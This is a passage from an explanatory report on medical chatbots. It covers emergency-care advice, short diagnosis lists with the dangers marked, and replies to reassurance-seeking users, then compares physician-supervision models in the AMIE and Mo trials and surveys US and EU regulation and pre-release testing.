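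Physicians who supervise chatbots seem to find the chatbots' advice on when to seek emergency care incomplete. In the Boston trial, one of the supervisors' three remarks to patients clarified this advice. The doctors who reviewed the restricted AMIE's notes often added more urgent care to the plan, and one of them added safety advice to the message for the patient. They did the same with notes written by clinicians, so the weakness is not unique to chatbots. Neither study measured whether clearer instructions get patients to hospital sooner.

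The harm again falls on anxious users. A list of eight symptoms to watch for gives them eight things to check, and Guo and colleagues counted such advice as a fault when the risk was tiny. Listing only one or two specific signs would probably do less harm, but the chatbot would be more likely to leave out the one that matters.

### A short list with the dangers marked

A chatbot could list the three most likely conditions and, on a separate line, any that are unlikely but too dangerous to ignore, with the question or test that would rule each one out. The woman with the tight chest might see muscle strain, acid reflux and angina, and below them a blood clot in the lung.

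In Boston, cutting AMIE's lists from seven entries to three would have lost 15 of the 88 correct diagnoses. The separate line is designed to restore only the dangerous ones, so a rare disease that is neither likely nor immediately dangerous would be left out.

Marking the dangerous diagnoses in a list may not stop doctors from anchoring on the first entry. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, when the first diagnosis on GPT-4's ranked list was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time. The list had no separate line for dangerous diagnoses, so the experiment didn't test whether one would help. A clinic can reduce anchoring by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the chatbot's. To filter out harmful suggestions that a model makes only occasionally, the clinic can run the model several times and keep only the suggestions that recur.

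The length of the explanation matters too. Doctors who reviewed the restricted AMIE's notes often shortened them by deleting its reasons for the list of diagnoses. Those reasons might have helped the next doctor notice a mistake.

### Answering an anxious person once

Cognitive-behavioural therapy suggests a different kind of reply for someone who keeps asking about the same symptom. On Monday, the chatbot answers the woman with two clear heart examinations properly and tells her which changes would alter its answer. On Thursday, after she has asked three more times, it might write:

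"As we discussed on Monday, two cardiologists examined this same tightness and found nothing wrong. You have asked about it every evening since, and another answer from me would probably calm you only for tonight, so I won't go over it again. If the tightness has changed, for example if it now comes on when you climb stairs, I'd like to know, because that is a new question."

The reply refers her to the answer she already has and points out the pattern. It does not repeat the reassurance, but it makes an exception for new symptoms. It could then suggest an alternative, such as waiting half an hour before checking her pulse.

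The available evidence is more about what chatbots write than how their replies affect people. The models in Wang's thesis sometimes pointed out reassurance seeking, and ChatGPT sometimes tried to interrupt Pan's checking, but neither study measured whether such replies worked. Guo and colleagues did not test replies of this kind. Support for the design therefore comes from therapy, where a patient has usually agreed to the plan beforehand and has a therapist to help with the distress. Someone who gets the same refusal from a chatbot, without that agreement or help, might just turn to another chatbot.

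Refusing to answer is not enough alone. When a patient actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, the restricted AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it could not discuss specific possibilities. This avoided both false reassurance and false alarm, but an anxious patient would have had to wait for the doctor's message without an answer.

The chatbot also needs a record of what the user has asked before. Guo and colleagues oppose giving AI companies details of people's mental health, because of the privacy risk, and want models to infer anxiety from the wording of a message. That could work for a frightened first message, but the wording of a calm question doesn't show that it is the fourth this week. Letting users turn on such a record themselves would be reasonable, though the people who most need it may be the least likely to do so.

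Developers' published policies address the problem only in general terms. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model should avoid fostering excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance. Both principles would support the reply above, but developers still have to decide how many times a chatbot should answer the same question about the same pain.

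### Three ways for a doctor to supervise

The three best-described forms of supervision differ mainly in when a doctor sees the chatbot's messages. In the Boston trial, a physician watched every chat live. At Alan, a French health insurer, a family doctor had to review each message from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024, *Conversational Medical AI*). With the restricted AMIE, a doctor reviews the case afterwards and must approve any diagnosis before the patient receives it.

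| | Live supervision | Review within 15 minutes | Doctor approves the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and models | AMIE; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Mo; models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | Restricted AMIE; Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Date | April–November 2025 | September–October 2024 | Published July 2025 |
| Completed chats | 100 with patients | 298 with patients | 60 with actors |
| What doctors did | Stopped no chats, made three remarks | Hid three of 1,265 messages, rated 45 "poor" | Withheld four of 60 draft messages |
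| Doctor's time | The whole chat and a debriefing | Not measured | About 60% of a text consultation |

Live supervision protects patients best, since the doctor can step in before anyone acts on bad advice. After each chat in Boston, the supervisor also talked to the patient and corrected any errors. But this takes more of doctors' time than having no chatbot, because the patient still sees another clinician later. Chats with older patients often took longer, as many typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource intensive and suggest using it as a standard for judging others.

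The trial also shows how easily a later check can fail. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's summary before the visit. If their review had been the only safeguard against AMIE's mistakes, more than a quarter of those visits would have had none.

Mo's doctors could hide a message, take over the chat or contact the patient directly, and they had to speak to the patient at the end. Alan says that reviewing every message ensures Mo's accuracy and relevance, but patients usually answered within about a minute, so they could read a bad message and reply long before the 15 minutes were up. The paper reports no harm from the three hidden messages. Doctors judged no conversation dangerous overall, although one contained a potentially dangerous inaccuracy. With 298 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be around 1%.

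Mo's task was also easier than a general chatbot's. It handed 41% of conversations straight to staff because they concerned insurance or paperwork, or because the person showed signs of mental distress. Patients who completed a chat were 33 on average. The doctors who rated Mo worked for the service, and most of the paper's authors work for Alan. A doctor had to rate about four messages per conversation, review the whole exchange and then write to the patient, which may take as long as answering the question. Lizée and colleagues leave the effect on workload to future research.

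### Does the doctor's review improve the diagnosis?

The Mo trial had a control group too, but it compared patients' experience, not the quality of diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues compared diagnoses, and their control clinicians worked under the same restrictions and review as AMIE. Actors played each of 60 patients three times, once for the restricted AMIE, once for a family doctor with little experience, and once for a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. AMIE and the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice, then write notes and a draft message to the patient. More experienced doctors reviewed this work without knowing who had written it.

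AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the family doctors and 63% for the other clinicians. None of its chats definitely contained medical advice, whereas 15% of the family doctors' did. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, who had no training for this unusual task. It's also hard to say exactly what counts as advice. Three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE chats agreed on only 80% of them.

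The doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, according to independent physicians. These physicians approved of the final decision in only half of AMIE's cases. In the rest, they mostly thought the notes needed different edits. Reviewing was also tiring. AMIE's notes were long, and doctors could not easily contact a patient to ask another question.

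The review still had some use, because the doctors corrected details that AMIE had invented or got wrong. In one case, AMIE had overlooked pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Catching one dangerous mistake could outweigh many pointless edits, but 60 cases are too few to show whether it does. The reviewers and the independent physicians may also have disagreed about what the notes were for. Even so, a clinic should not assume that a doctor's signature makes a diagnosis better.

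The delay can also be dangerous. The researchers' definition of medical advice includes recommending tests, referrals and "other interventions". Read strictly, this would stop the chatbot from telling a man with crushing chest pain to go to hospital until a doctor had opened his notes. Such a system needs a rule that overrides the ban on advice when a patient reports warning signs.

### Supervision for millions of people

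If a review takes 60% as long as a consultation, a doctor can look after five patients in the time three consultations would have taken. But the 60% comes from a comparison with text consultations in an earlier study. Doctors type more slowly than they talk, so reviews may save less time when compared with ordinary visits.

Consumer use is far larger. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figure of more than 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about health. If a doctor spent five minutes on each of them, that would take more than 400,000 doctors working eight-hour days. Reviewing one person in 100 would take about 4,000 doctors, which a large company could conceivably pay for, but it would be difficult to choose the right people to review.

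One safeguard is to refer only the questions a chatbot can't answer to health professionals. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India. When it can't answer one, nurse-midwives vote on an answer, which the system can then reuse. This works if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Medical chatbots often can't. AMIE, for example, became more confident during a conversation whether or not it was right. Referring conversations based on warning signs would probably be safer than relying on the model's confidence, but it would miss every patient who had a warning sign and never mentioned it.

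### What regulators require

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for and who uses it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that in 2016 Congress exempted tools for clinicians that meet four criteria. Broadly, the tool must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support the clinician's decision without replacing it, and must let the clinician see the basis for its advice.

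The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for some tools that give a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises that tools are likely to escape regulation if they offer "options rather than commands" and show the reasoning behind them, but not if they issue time-critical instructions or their logic is hidden from the user.

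The preference for options is based on the assumption that they leave a doctor freer to disagree. Spitzer and colleagues' result with ranked lists is a reason to test that assumption.

Tools that advise patients do not get this exemption, and CITI Program, a training organisation, describes them as "generally device territory". US rules are therefore stricter on paper for a chatbot that diagnoses patients than for one that helps their doctors. But general chatbots have reached the public without FDA review, because their makers present them as sources of information and say they do not replace a doctor.

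In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the approach would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing someone's actions, to acting without a person. Explaining what angina is would rank low on both scales, while telling a woman with chest pain to stay at home would rank much higher. Functions for patients might need tighter controls because lay people are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

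The paper contains 26 questions and imposes no duties. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the proposals for checking devices before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but those for monitoring devices afterwards may need new legal powers. Monitoring may matter more because chatbots change so often. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reviewed the responses.

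The European Union also regulates software according to the maker's stated purpose. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body before sale, whether patients or clinicians use it. The requirements are stricter if an error could cause death or serious harm. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also treats software with a medical purpose as a device. British rules derive from an older EU law that puts more software in the lowest risk class, where makers can largely certify their own products. In both places, the device rules usually don't cover a general chatbot if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, even if millions of people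 use it for diagnosis.

### Should chatbots pass a test before release?

The ChatGPT Health study is a good argument for testing these products before release. Ramaswamy and colleagues put their questions to the chatbot in only three days. Whatever one thinks of the 52% figure, a similar test could have caught the crisis banner disappearing when a suicidal man adds normal blood results before the public encountered that fault. People at home also have no supervisor, so they depend more on the product being safe from the start.

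The argument against waiting is that delay can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers among others, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The point holds for anyone who would otherwise see no doctor, but its weight depends on whether the chatbot helps such people. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot did no better than people with a search engine, so delaying those 2024 models by a few months would have done their users little harm, though delaying a better chatbot would do more.

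Another objection to approval is that it applies to a version that may be replaced within two months. Requiring a full review of every update would discourage companies from fixing faults, but allowing every update without review would make the first review nearly meaningless.

The FDA's proposal tries to get around this by treating the chatbot more like a doctor. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes a "competency-based approach", and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the agency as saying that the approach was inspired "at a high level" by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. A junior doctor passes exams, works under supervision and gradually gains independence. Similarly, a doctor could approve every diagnosis a chatbot makes at first, then let it handle colds alone once it has performed well enough.

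The analogy is imperfect because exam results are a weaker guide to a chatbot's performance than to a junior doctor's. In the Bean trial, a model's exam results did not predict how well its users would do. A chatbot can also change overnight after an update, unlike a junior doctor. The supervised stage would therefore have to count for more than the exam, and part of it would have to be repeated after major updates.

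### Which safeguard goes first?

Safeguards can contradict one another. Suppose the woman with two clear heart examinations writes on the fifth evening that the tightness now comes on when she climbs stairs. Under the warning-sign rule, she should see a doctor the same day, but under the reassurance policy, the chatbot should decline to answer. The warning-sign rule has to come first, because a needless appointment does much less harm than a missed heart attack.

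That order works only if the rules are narrow. If any chest pain triggered a rule, it would override the reassurance policy every evening, and she would never get the reply designed for her. A rule triggered by a change since her last examination would leave the policy in place until such a change occurred. Applying it would also require information about what the cardiologists examined, either from her records or from a few careful questions.

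If a chatbot answers questions about new symptoms but not old ones, a user may learn this and start to find new symptoms. The chatbot could require stronger evidence each time, but that would delay its response when she was really ill. Under any rule, how much extra caution is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a missed emergency against a needless visit.

The conflict between short and long lists is easier to reduce, because the chatbot can consider more conditions later. A strained muscle, for example, should improve within a couple of weeks. The chatbot can show the patient three conditions now and advise them to come back if the pain hasn't improved by then, when it can consider the rare disease it left out. The doctor can have the longer list from the start, with the dangerous entries marked. Advice to come back doesn't help a patient whose rare disease causes harm in the first week,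 or one who feels a little better and never returns.
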